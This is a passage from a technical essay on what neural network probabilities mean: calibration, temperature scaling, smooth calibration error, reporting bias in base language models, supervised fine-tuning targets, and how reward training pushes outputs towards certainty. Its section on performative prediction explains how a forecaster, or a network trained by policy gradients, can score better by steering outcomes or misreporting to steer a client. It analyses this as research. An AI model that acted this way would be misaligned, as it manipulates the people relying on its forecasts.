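More flexible corrections can do worse. One alternative, matrix scaling, computes each new logit from all the old ones. On CIFAR-100 this meant fitting more than 10,000 parameters to 5,000 images. The correction itself overfitted, and the ECE of the 110-layer network rose to 25.49%.

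The overconfidence found in 2017 was a feature of one generation of networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the best image classifiers of that time were well calibrated compared with earlier ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that still newer models were underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly but had an ECE of 0.094, because it was right more often than its outputs implied. An older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. All these networks were trained with a proper loss, so knowing the loss is not enough to predict whether a network will be overconfident or underconfident.

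### Data unlike the training data

The classical guarantee concerns the average score over the training distribution. If an input never occurs in training, the network's output for it does not affect the training loss, so the scoring rule does not favour the true probability there. The output instead depends on how the network extrapolates.

If classes occur at different rates in training and in use, the outputs can be adjusted with an exact correction, which Richard and Lippmann list among the benefits of reading outputs as probabilities. Suppose half the scans in a training set show a disease, but only 10% of the patients at a clinic have it. An output of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. The odds of disease before seeing a scan were 1 to 1 in training and are 1 to 9 at the clinic, so the corrected odds are 2.33 / 9 = 0.26, a probability of 0.21. The correction is valid only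 if sick patients' scans look the same in both places, and healthy patients' scans do too.

When the inputs themselves change, no such formula is available. Hekler and colleagues tested networks on photographs altered by 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the older networks became increasingly overconfident. The newer ones started out underconfident, and their ECE fell as the images got worse because the shift toward overconfidence partly cancelled that initial error. The lower ECE is therefore weak evidence that their outputs can be trusted on other unfamiliar data.

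Recalibrating a network on ordinary photographs can remove an error that had been offsetting another. For EVA, a newer network, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and by 0.034 at the fifth. Any guarantee for a fitted temperature, as for the network itself, applies only to data like those used to fit it.

### Calibration without the true probabilities

A network can be calibrated while its predictions are far from the true probability of each case, like a forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) studied when training achieves this weaker property. They set overfitting aside by analyzing the expected loss on new cases.

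Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibrated probabilities, even if the algorithm finds the best model of its kind. One counterexample uses logistic regression, which computes a logit as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In half the cases the outcome is 0 and the single input x is spread evenly between −3 and 1. In the other half the outcome is 1 and x is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression cannot match these jumps because its output changes smoothly with x. Its log loss is lowest when the logit is about 1.45x. At x = 0.5 it then outputs 0.67, although only half of such cases turn out to be 1. Logistic regression could instead output a constant 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the log loss would be higher.

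In this case, a simple adjustment of the outputs would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot make it. An adjustment is a function that computes a new output from the network's output alone. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment lowers its expected loss. For example, if cases with an output of 0.9 come true 80% of the time, changing 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the loss. Once every output matches its frequency, any further change raises the loss.

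Suppose a predictor outputs 0.9 for half of all cases and 0.1 for the other half, and the event happens in 80% of the first half and 20% of the second. The adjustment

κ(v) = 0.125 + 0.75v

turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.1 into 0.2. The expected Brier loss falls from 0.17 to 0.16. No other adjustment does better, because each output now equals its frequency.

The post-processing gap is the most that such adjustments can reduce the expected loss, and in this example it is 0.01. The definition allows only gradual adjustments, since a network could hardly reproduce a function with many jumps. For the Brier score, the amount added to an output may change by no more than the output does. Here the added amount is 0.125 − 0.25v, which changes a quarter as fast as v.

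Błasiok and colleagues relate the gap to a measure called the smooth calibration error. To compute it, multiply each error (the outcome minus the forecast) by a weight that depends on the forecast, and average over all cases. The weights must lie between −1 and 1 and vary gradually in the same sense. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that any such weighting gives, and the theorem states that

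(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

In the example, the smooth calibration error is 0.04, and 0.0016 ≤ 0.01 ≤ 0.08. A predictor is therefore close to calibrated exactly when gradual adjustments can reduce its loss only slightly. Gradual weights also avoid the sudden jumps of the exact ECE. For the forecaster who gives 0.501 on rainy days and 0.499 on dry ones, the ECE is 0.499 but the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005. A similar theorem holds for the log loss, with adjustments applied to the logits.

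This suggests why deep networks are often calibrated without later correction. A few extra layers can compute a gradual adjustment to the network's outputs, so if one would noticeably lower the loss, further training would probably have found it. Błasiok and colleagues present this as a heuristic. It also fits the history, because calibration on new data requires that no such adjustment would noticeably lower the loss on that data. The image classifiers of 2017 were trained until they fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. A language model that sees most of its text only once has a training loss close to its loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues later extended the argument from single labels to the meaning of whole answers.

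Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, replaced part of the heuristic with a proof for finite data. They consider two-class problems and add to the average training loss a penalty of λ times the squared size of the fitted function. If the family of functions contains every gradual adjustment of its members, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most

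√(λ + optimisation error),

where the optimisation error is the distance from the lowest penalised loss. With λ = 0.01 and perfect optimisation, the bound is 0.1. For new data the bound has two more terms, which shrink as the dataset grows. A smaller λ tightens the first part of the bound but permits more complicated functions, which need more data.

The condition on the family is hard to meet. Fujisawa and Futami show that it holds with a single input for one kernel method, a model that predicts from similarity to the training examples. It fails for the same method with several inputs, where they prove a weaker guarantee. Their proofs for specific models do not extend to deep networks.

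### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

Some forecasts change what they predict. If a widely read newspaper predicts a run on a bank, customers may withdraw their money because of the prediction. Suppose announcing a probability q makes the chance of a run 0.2 + 0.6q. An honest forecaster must announce a probability that is still right after readers react, so q = 0.2 + 0.6q, and the only solution is q = 0.5.

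The expected Brier loss is the variance of the resulting outcome plus the squared difference between the report q and the resulting chance. This sum equals 0.2 + 0.2q(1 − q).

| Announced q | Resulting chance | Uncertainty | Squared gap | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 0.2000 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.0100 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.2500 |
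| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.0100 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 0.2000 |

The self-consistent report has the highest loss, and reports of 0 and 1 tie for the lowest. A report of 0 or 1 is off by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the loss, but it also makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the loss by 0.09. The log loss rules out reports of 0 and 1, but its best reports are about 0.165 and 0.835, and a report of 0.165 produces a chance of 0.30.

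*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where exactly one report is self-consistent but a different report gets a better expected score. It also shows that when the relation between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that a best report short of certainty is also self-consistent.

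The size of the error depends on the strength of the forecast's influence on the outcome, measured as the change in the outcome's probability per unit change in the forecast. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the forecast with the best expected score can differ from the resulting probability by up to half that strength. If raising a forecast by 10 percentage points raises the probability by 2 points, the strength is 0.2 and the error can reach 10 points.

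A different proper rule can help when there are only two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, built a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in one model of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that bring the best report as close as desired to the resulting probability, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the report influences the outcome. These rules can penalize a misreport near one probability vastly more than the same misreport near another, which would make them awkward for paying people or training networks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

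Their other remedies change what the forecaster optimises. In one, the forecaster treats the current chance as fixed, chooses the best report for it, and repeats this after the chance has changed in response. If the forecaster first announces 0.9, the chance of a run becomes 0.74. Announcing 0.74 makes it 0.644, announcing 0.644 makes it 0.586, and the sequence approaches 0.5. A prediction market has a similar effect if each trader is too small to move the price much, because a trader then gains little by influencing the outcome.

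Boeken and colleagues instead subtract the uncertainty from the loss. In the bank example, this leaves the squared gap, (0.4q − 0.2)², which is zero only at 0.5. The client doesn't know the resulting chance, so they have to estimate the uncertainty from at least two outcomes under the same forecast.

They also consider forecasts that are conditional on how people respond. Suppose a forecast of many infections leads a government to impose distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few infections leads it to do nothing. No single forecast of infections can then be right, but a conditional forecast of many without distancing and few with it can be. Scoring conditional forecasts in the ordinary way can still reward a false one, as an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm shows. A client will choose whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances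 are 0.5 and 0.25. Honest forecasts lead the client to the first project and give an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster who gives the first project only 0.2 and the second its true 0.25 steers the client to the second and expects a loss of 0.19, because the false forecast for the untried first project is never scored.

Self-consistency also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In another bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the reports 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Each is accurate once announced, but depositors would much prefer 0.1. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always achievable, however the forecasts affect the events, but adds that such forecasts are often undesirable.

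### Past data and live outcomes

Most training on a proper loss uses records of past events. Changing the output for a past day or an existing web page changes the loss but cannot change the outcome. If a forecast would have made its event more predictable, that effect does not lower the loss, and the average gradient still moves the output towards the frequency in the records.

When a network trains on live outcomes, the result depends on how the algorithm computes its updates. Suppose the network's announced forecast in the bank example is 0.6, which makes the chance of a run 0.56. One method computes the slope of the Brier loss after the outcome is known, treating that outcome as if it had been fixed in advance. The average slope is 2(0.6 − 0.56) = 0.08, which is positive, so training lowers the forecast towards 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions this method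 leads to self-consistent forecasts, even though the forecasts affect the data the network trains on.

A second method tries slightly different forecasts and makes the ones that score better more likely. It follows the slope of the whole expected loss. That loss is 0.2 + 0.2q(1 − q), and its slope at q = 0.6 is −0.04, so training now raises the forecast until it reaches 1. Policy gradients, the usual family of methods for training on reward, work this way. Developers can also reward influence on events indirectly. If they train many networks with the first method and keep the one with the best live score, they favour networks whose forecasts make events easier to predict.

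## Are a pretrained language model's probabilities about text or about the world?

A base model trains on existing documents, which its forecasts cannot change, and learns to predict text. Its probabilities therefore describe how writers continue a passage. They match frequencies in the world only where writers report events faithfully and completely.

### What the log loss on a document rewards

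The log loss on a whole document is the sum of the log losses for its tokens:

−ln q(w₁, …, w_T) = Σ −ln q(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}).

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 to the three tokens of a document, it gives the whole document a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, and its log loss is 0.693 + 1.609 + 0.105 = 2.41.

The same opening words occur in many documents with different continuations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which writers might follow with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". Suppose the passage occurs ten times in the training text, followed by "doctor" five times, "lawyer" three times and each of the others once. The average loss at these ten positions is

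−0.5 ln q(doctor) − 0.3 ln q(lawyer) − 0.1 ln q(reviewer) − 0.1 ln q(mother).

This is the expected log loss with text frequencies in place of the true distribution p. It equals the entropy of those frequencies, 1.168, plus the KL divergence between the frequencies and the outputs. Outputs of 0.25 for every token would give a loss of 1.386, and only outputs equal to the frequencies, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, reach the minimum. A model that minimises the loss perfectly outputs, for every context, the frequency with which each token follows that context in the training text.

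Softmax never outputs zero, so when some tokens never follow a context, a network can approach the minimum loss but not reach it. Thrampoulidis studied a linear model with a fixed representation of each context and found that, under certain conditions on the data, gradient descent keeps pushing the logits of the missing tokens further below the rest. The gaps between the other logits converge to the log of the ratio between the tokens' probabilities, which is ln(0.5 / 0.3) = 0.51 for "doctor" and "lawyer".

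Long passages rarely repeat exactly, so a network that only minimised the loss on its training documents would memorise them and give nearly all the probability to the one token that followed each passage. A more useful target is each token's frequency after a passage across all the documents that the same process could have produced. A network can estimate this by generalising from similar passages. Wagner and Abend concede that a single fixed distribution is a simplification, since language keeps changing.

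### Three answers for one biased coin

Suppose Wagner and Abend's weighted coin lands heads 60% of the time, and writers report every heads but only half of the tails. Out of 100 tosses, they report 60 heads and 20 tails, so 75% of the reported tosses are heads.

| Question | Wagner and Abend's term | Output for heads |
|---|---|---|
| How often do writers say "heads"? | Source distribution estimation | 0.75 |
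| How often does the coin land heads? | Target distribution estimation | 0.60 |
| Which side should one guess? | Response prediction | 1 |

Source distribution estimation means learning, from samples, the distribution that produced them. Target distribution estimation uses the same samples to learn a different distribution, which requires some knowledge of how the two are related. Someone who knows that writers omit half of the tails can double the 20 reported tails to 40 and recover the true 0.60 probability of heads. Response prediction means learning a function that returns a single output for each input, usually to make as few errors as possible. Guessing heads every time is right on 60% of tosses, while guessing heads on a random 60% of tosses and tails on the rest is right on only 52%.

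Pretraining is source distribution estimation. On these reports, the expected log loss is 0.562 for an output of 0.75 and 0.612 for an output of 0.60, the coin's actual chance of heads. A base model that output 0.60 would therefore score worse, and further training would move it away from the correct chance.

The wording of a passage can still make any of the three numbers the right text frequency. If a narrator has clearly been recording every toss, the next entry is "heads" 60% of the time. If a character who knows the coin's bias has to guess the next toss, a sensible character always says "heads", so the correct output is 1, or somewhat less because real people guess less consistently. The same contrast appears in grammar. A base model should give "are" its usual frequency after "The keys to the cabinet". When asked which word is most likely to come next, it should give "are" almost all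 the probability, provided that "are" is the most common continuation. Hu and Levy (2023) treated a mismatch between the outputs for two such prompts as a fault in the model, and Wagner and Abend reply that the outputs should differ.

Actual base models estimate these frequencies imperfectly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave several small open models 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and all the models favoured heads. A model would learn that preference from text, because people who make up sequences of coin flips start with heads more than 80% of the time (*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, 2024). But stating in the prompt how often the coin lands heads had little effect on the base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Writers seldom contradict what they have just said about a coin, so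 this looks like a failure to learn the text frequencies. Adding as few as three example flips to the prompt brought the outputs much closer to the stated bias, though they did not match it even with 100 examples.

*BayesBench* (2026) showed models up to 100 flips and asked them to "Predict the next flip". Larger models' probabilities often moved towards 0 or 1 even when the flips supported a probability far from both. *BayesBench* counts this as overconfidence. But the prompt is a request for a guess, and the best guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. Some of these outputs may therefore be good predictions of the response.

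### When text frequencies match event frequencies

Wagner and Abend state that the probability of the words equals the probability of the event if the writer has seen the outcome and always reports it faithfully. A weather station's daily records nearly meet this condition, so a base model continuing them could output real frequencies of rain. Exam questions printed with their answer keys also nearly meet it, which may help explain why base models can be well calibrated on them.

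Writers usually leave out what readers already know. People breathe all the time but rarely write about it, as *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out. Gordon and Van Durme described this gap between text and the world in 2013, and researchers call it reporting bias.

Wagner and Abend use the example of banana colour, taken from *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021). In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana", so green accounts for 81% of the uses of these two phrases. Yet most people agree that bananas are typically yellow. Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours, and compared the ratings with the books. Writers named a colour in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour,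 such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

Language models of that time had the same bias. For objects with one typical colour, the colour that appeared most often with the object in the books was correct 44% of the time, and the best model of each of the three types Paik and colleagues tested scored between 34% and 43%. A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave much larger models five worked examples each. GPT-3 reached 82% and PaLM 81%, and their outputs correlated more strongly with human judgments than with the counts from books.

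This result is compatible with pure text prediction. The prompt began "It is known that most bananas have the color", and a writer who begins that way will probably name the typical colour. The colour word's frequency after the whole prompt can therefore be right even if the frequency of the two-word phrase is misleading. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have learned how writers use "most", or may have memorised longer passages. Colour may also be an unusually easy case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that a black shoe and a black horse share roughly the same colour, so models that learn from images and captions can transfer the word from one object to another. "Before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes that look nothing alike, and captions seldom mention time, so such concepts are much harder to learn.

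Text also differs from the world because it includes fiction and common errors. In a novel, whether a lottery ticket wins depends on the plot, not the real odds. Wagner and Abend also imagine asking a model whether the Earth is flat or round. Based on a survey of American adults, a model that matched popular opinion would answer "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" the rest. One user in ten would then get a false answer, perhaps confidently worded.

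Text frequencies can also be too low. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, though only about 60% of individual statements are correct. Writers often copy each other, so their errors are rarely this independent.

### Supervised fine-tuning has a proper loss and a different target

SFT keeps the log loss but changes the text, so a perfect learner outputs the frequency with which demonstrators would respond in each way.

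Suppose developers ask demonstrators to predict tosses of the 60% coin, and all of them write "heads". The log loss is lowest when the model gives "heads" a probability of 1, which is 0.4 above the coin's chance of landing heads, even though the loss is strictly proper and the learner is perfect. Similarly, if demonstrators answer factual questions correctly 70% of the time and write their best guesses without hedging, a model that has learned to predict those guesses gives each one a probability near 1 but is right only 70% of the time. If demonstrators disagree, an output of 0.7 for A means that 70% of them would write A.

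Demonstrators can put their uncertainty into words instead. Wagner and Abend compare a bare date of birth with the same date followed by an admission of doubt. A writer with no better candidate should give the same date whether or not they are sure of it, so the date need not be less probable when doubt follows. Wagner and Abend therefore criticise studies that treat a model's probability of generating an answer as its confidence and then fault the model because its wording does not match. Their argument concerns what a perfect responder would output, but an imperfect responder's generation probabilities may still help to predict which answers are correct.

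*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the average log probability of model outputs, and that more passes over the training data raised it further. The changes in log probability were often due to factors other than output quality, such as how closely an example resembled the training data.

Developers can also change the target on purpose. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) observes that when a model gives a demonstrated token a low probability, the token may be a doubtful choice, or the model may lack the knowledge the example is meant to teach. Its method mixes the demonstrated token with a distribution that blends the model's own outputs with a teacher model's, and gives the demonstrated token more weight when the model already gives it a high probability. A perfect learner would then output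 this mixture, which need not match how often demonstrators use each token.

Guessing the most likely answer does not explain every extreme output. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) described a person blindly drawing one marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, although the correct chance is just over 50%. A good guesser would also choose red, but the researchers had told the chat models to match the numbers in the text. GPT-4o-mini often chose whichever colour came first, regardless of the counts. Both models had been through reward training as well as SFT, so these results can't show which stage was responsible.

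### Adding up the ways to say one answer

A model spreads its probability for an answer over all the strings that can express it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of asking which North American nation has the most people. The table gives invented probabilities for the possible responses.

| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.40 |
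| USA | 0.25 |
| United States of America | 0.14 |
| U.S. of A. | 0.01 |
| Canada | 0.05 |
| All other strings | 0.15 |

The first four responses give the same answer, and their probabilities add up to 0.80. Taking the top string's probability of 0.40 as the model's confidence in that answer would understate it by half. In a multiple-choice test that offered only "U.S. of A." and "Canada", the model would appear to prefer Canada. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3 made this kind of mistake.

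The probability of an answer y is therefore

P(y | prompt) = Σ P(w | prompt),

where the sum runs over every string w that means y. Nobody can list all these strings, so researchers estimate the sum from samples. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups sampled responses by meaning, adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy of the totals. If a model has three phrasings of one answer, each with a probability of one third, the entropy over strings is 1.10 but the entropy over meanings is zero. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) first rescales the probabilities of the sampled strings so that they sum to one. Strings with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which ignores the other 0.96.

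In the marble problems, Lovering and colleagues added up the probabilities of each colour word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. The base models still gave the two colours a combined probability of only 30 to 54%, because a sentence can continue in many other ways. Probabilities of 0.2 for red and 0.2 for blue are hard to interpret if the other 0.6 went to continuations that might name the colour later.

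Choosing the best answer sometimes requires less information than measuring confidence. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that counting synonyms cannot change the top choice if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the best two. For example, if two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.20 and the remaining 0.25 is outside the list, synonyms could raise the second option to at most 0.45. The first option's total could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80.

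Holtzman and colleagues instead divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". An option then no longer ranks low merely because its wording is rare. On a common-sense test, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7%. The ratios can exceed one, so they rank the options but are not probabilities.

### Base models as simulators

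Some AI alignment researchers express the predictive reading by calling a base model a simulator. On this account, the network resembles a law of physics for text. It specifies how any passage is likely to continue, and repeatedly sampling a token and appending it to the passage produces one possible continuation. Characters in the text can have goals and opinions, and a different prompt can produce characters with opposite ones. If a story has a conspiracy theorist explain the shape of the Earth, a probability of 0.9 for "flat" is a prediction about that character's words.

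Pretraining uses only existing text, so it does not reward a model for steering a story towards passages that are easier to predict. It also does not reward correcting human mistakes, so a better base model should reproduce them more accurately where the context makes them likely.

Critics can accept all this and still object that matching text does not show what the network represents inside. Thrampoulidis notes that when a model has enough parameters, infinitely many parameter settings can reach the lowest training loss. The output probabilities do not fully determine even the logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The blog post *What does a language model model?* suggests that the size of the logits may still indicate how familiar a passage is, because training drives some logits to extremes on familiar passages and barely changes them on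 bizarre ones. It leaves open whether anyone can make this precise.

A network reading a long list of coin flips could output 0.7 for heads because it keeps a running estimate of the coin's bias, or because it has memorised how such lists usually continue. Gupta and colleagues tested models on lists of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. In some cases, the outputs almost exactly followed a running estimate that gives older flips less weight. A network that keeps such an estimate would behave this way, but Gupta and colleagues do not claim that the models explicitly perform Bayesian inference. Distinguishing the two mechanisms would take evidence from inside the network, or lists so unlike the training text that memorised patterns would fail. Even then, it would remain disputed whether a running estimate counts as a belief.

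## What do a network's outputs represent when it is trained on reward?

A base model's outputs estimate how often each token follows a passage. Reward training adjusts these outputs so that the model gives high-scoring answers more often. After this training, an output of 0.9 for an answer means the model will give that answer 90% of the time. With the simplest reward, training moves the output away from the probability that the answer is right, even if the two were equal at the start.

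### The reward objective

Let π(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a to a question, and let R(a) be the average reward for that answer. Reward training raises the expected reward,

J = Σ π(a) R(a),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Each term is an output probability multiplied by a number that does not depend on the outputs, so J is linear in them. Moving 0.1 of probability from B to A always changes J by 0.1 × (R(A) − R(B)), whether A currently has a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. If A earns more on average than every other answer, the best policy gives A all the probability.

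*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) describes a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. Suppose 60% of such patients have appendicitis and 40% have a stone. A model that earns a point for each correct diagnosis does best by answering "appendicitis" every time, so training pushes its output for that answer to nearly 1. A doctor who took that output as the chance of appendicitis might not order the urine test that could reveal a stone.

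With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, R(a) is the chance that a is right, and J is the chance that the model answers correctly. J is then the linear score, which pays a forecaster the probability placed on what happened and is improper. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, splits this reward exactly into a proper part and a remainder:

π(correct answer) = ½ (1 − Brier loss) + ½ Σ π(a)².

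The Brier loss here adds up the squared errors for all the options. The sum in the last term is the chance that two independent samples from the model agree. It grows whenever probability concentrates on one answer, right or wrong, so Fan calls the last term the sharpening term. The table shows both parts for a two-option question where A is right 70% of the time.

| Output for A | ½ (1 − Brier loss) | Sharpening term | Expected reward |
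|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Above 0.7, raising the output makes it a worse forecast, but the sharpening term gains more than the Brier part loses.

Most exam questions have one fixed answer, so "right 70% of the time" must refer to a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart. In Fan's example, the usual method gives answer A, which is correct for 70% of the problems in a group. The other 30% contain a subtle condition that makes B correct. If the model could detect that condition, giving the correct answer to each problem a probability of 1 would be best under both the Brier score and the reward. The two conflict only where the model is uncertain, which is where a user would most want an honest probability.

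### The policy gradient with two options

In REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, the model samples an answer a, and each of the network's weights then changes in proportion to the reward times the slope of ln π(a). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, explain why this works. The slope of ln π(a) is the slope of π(a) divided by π(a). The model samples a with probability π(a), which cancels the division, so the average update follows the slope of J. The algorithm needs only the score of each sampled answer, so R(a) need not be known in advance.

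For two options, let π be the output for A and let d be A's logit minus B's. Softmax gives π = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), and the slope of π with respect to d is π(1 − π). The slope of ln π is therefore 1 − π, and the slope of ln(1 − π), the term for B, is −π. The model samples A with probability π and is then right 70% of the time. It samples B with probability 1 − π and is then right 30% of the time. The average push on d is

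π × 0.7 × (1 − π) + (1 − π) × 0.3 × (−π) = π(1 − π)(0.7 − 0.3).

This is positive for every output between 0 and 1. The log loss on the same questions pushes d by 0.7 − π, which changes sign at π = 0.7.

| Output for A | Push from reward | Push from log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.100 | +0.20 |
| 0.7 | +0.084 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.036 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | +0.004 | −0.29 |

If a model starts reward training with a calibrated output of 0.7 for answer A, training pushes that output towards 1. A is still right 70% of the time, and the model still cannot recognise the exceptions. Its accuracy rises from 58% to almost 70% because it now gives A nearly every time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that models trained with a reward of 1 or 0 will be overconfident if users read their outputs as probabilities.

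Updates change the output less as it approaches 1, so a real training run stops before reaching 1. With small steps and a starting output of 0.5, reaching 0.9 takes about 3.7 times as many updates as reaching 0.7, and reaching 0.99 takes about 30 times as many as reaching 0.7. Suppose three questions all start at 0.5, and A is right 55%, 70% and 90% of the time. When the output for the 70% question reaches 0.90, the outputs for the other two are 0.69 and 0.95. All three are too high. They are in the correct order, but that depends on where they started. If the 55% question had started at 0.9, its output would now be 0.92, above that of the 70% question.

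Fan measured this kind of sharpening in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model, before and after 150 updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that subtracts the average score on each problem from the score of each attempt. On 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of a single sample at a temperature of 1 rose from 38.8% to 51.4%. At a temperature of 0.6, the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 samples fell from 68.0% to 66.8%, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 16 stayed at 83.6%. Most of the gain thus came from giving already frequent answers more often. This was a short run on a small model. Reward training can also teach a model things it could not do before, because a lucky success becomes training data.

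### When several answers are right

Many tasks accept more than one answer, such as different programs that pass the same tests. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five outputs, to which the base model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are correct. A policy that always produces the first output earns an expected reward of 1. So does a policy that keeps the base model's proportions among the correct outputs, giving them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Every other split among the three also earns 1, so the objective does not favour any split over another.

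The split between correct answers depends on the path of training, which favours whichever is already ahead. The average push on an answer's logit is π(a)(R(a) − J), where J is the average reward. Suppose A and B are both correct and earn a reward of 1, with outputs of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong answer C earns 0 and has the remaining 0.2. J is 0.8, so the pushes are +0.12 for A, +0.04 for B and −0.16 for C. A's lead over B grows, although both earn the same reward, because the model samples A more often. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) tracked the exact probabilities in a small simulation with three correct outputs, and the probability eventually concentrated on the one the policy had preferred at the start. A ratio of three to one between two answers may therefore be left over from pretraining and enlarged by sampling, so it isn't evidence that one answer is better.

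*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can keep losing diversity after it has stopped making mistakes. The model finds paths through a graph and receives a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. The paper measures diversity by the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the valid next nodes to the model's outputs, which is zero when all valid next nodes are equally likely. Once the model gives invalid nodes zero probability, the expected divergence after each update is at least as large as the divergence before it.

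The reason is that each update depends on a random sample. With n valid nodes and logits f₁, …, fₙ, the divergence is

ln(Σ exp(fₖ)) − (average logit) − ln n.

When every sample receives a reward of 1, an update leaves the average logit unchanged, and the expected change in each logit is zero. But ln(Σ exp(fₖ)) is convex, so random changes in the logits raise it on average. For example, if two valid nodes each have an output of 0.5 and the learning rate is 1, the output of the sampled node rises to 0.73, which makes the model more likely to sample that node again.

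Wang and colleagues also tested this with a one-layer transformer on a random graph of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs of start and target nodes. The number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model produced only one path per pair. As diversity ran out, accuracy on new pairs began to fall.

The theorem applies to the plain algorithm, in which every success raises the probability of the sampled path. Algorithms that subtract the average score make no update when all attempts at a problem succeed, so this drift stops at that point. They still widen the probability gaps between correct answers while some attempts are failing. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) extends the argument from single answers to whole strategies, and concludes that collapse onto one strategy is intrinsic to RLVR without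 further safeguards.

### Mixed strategies

Reward training doesn't always favour outputs near 0 or 1. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can learn a player's habits, the safest policy plays each move with probability one third. If a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, a player who chooses rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time loses an average of 0.25 per round to an opponent who always plays paper. Equal probabilities guarantee an average of zero against any opponent.

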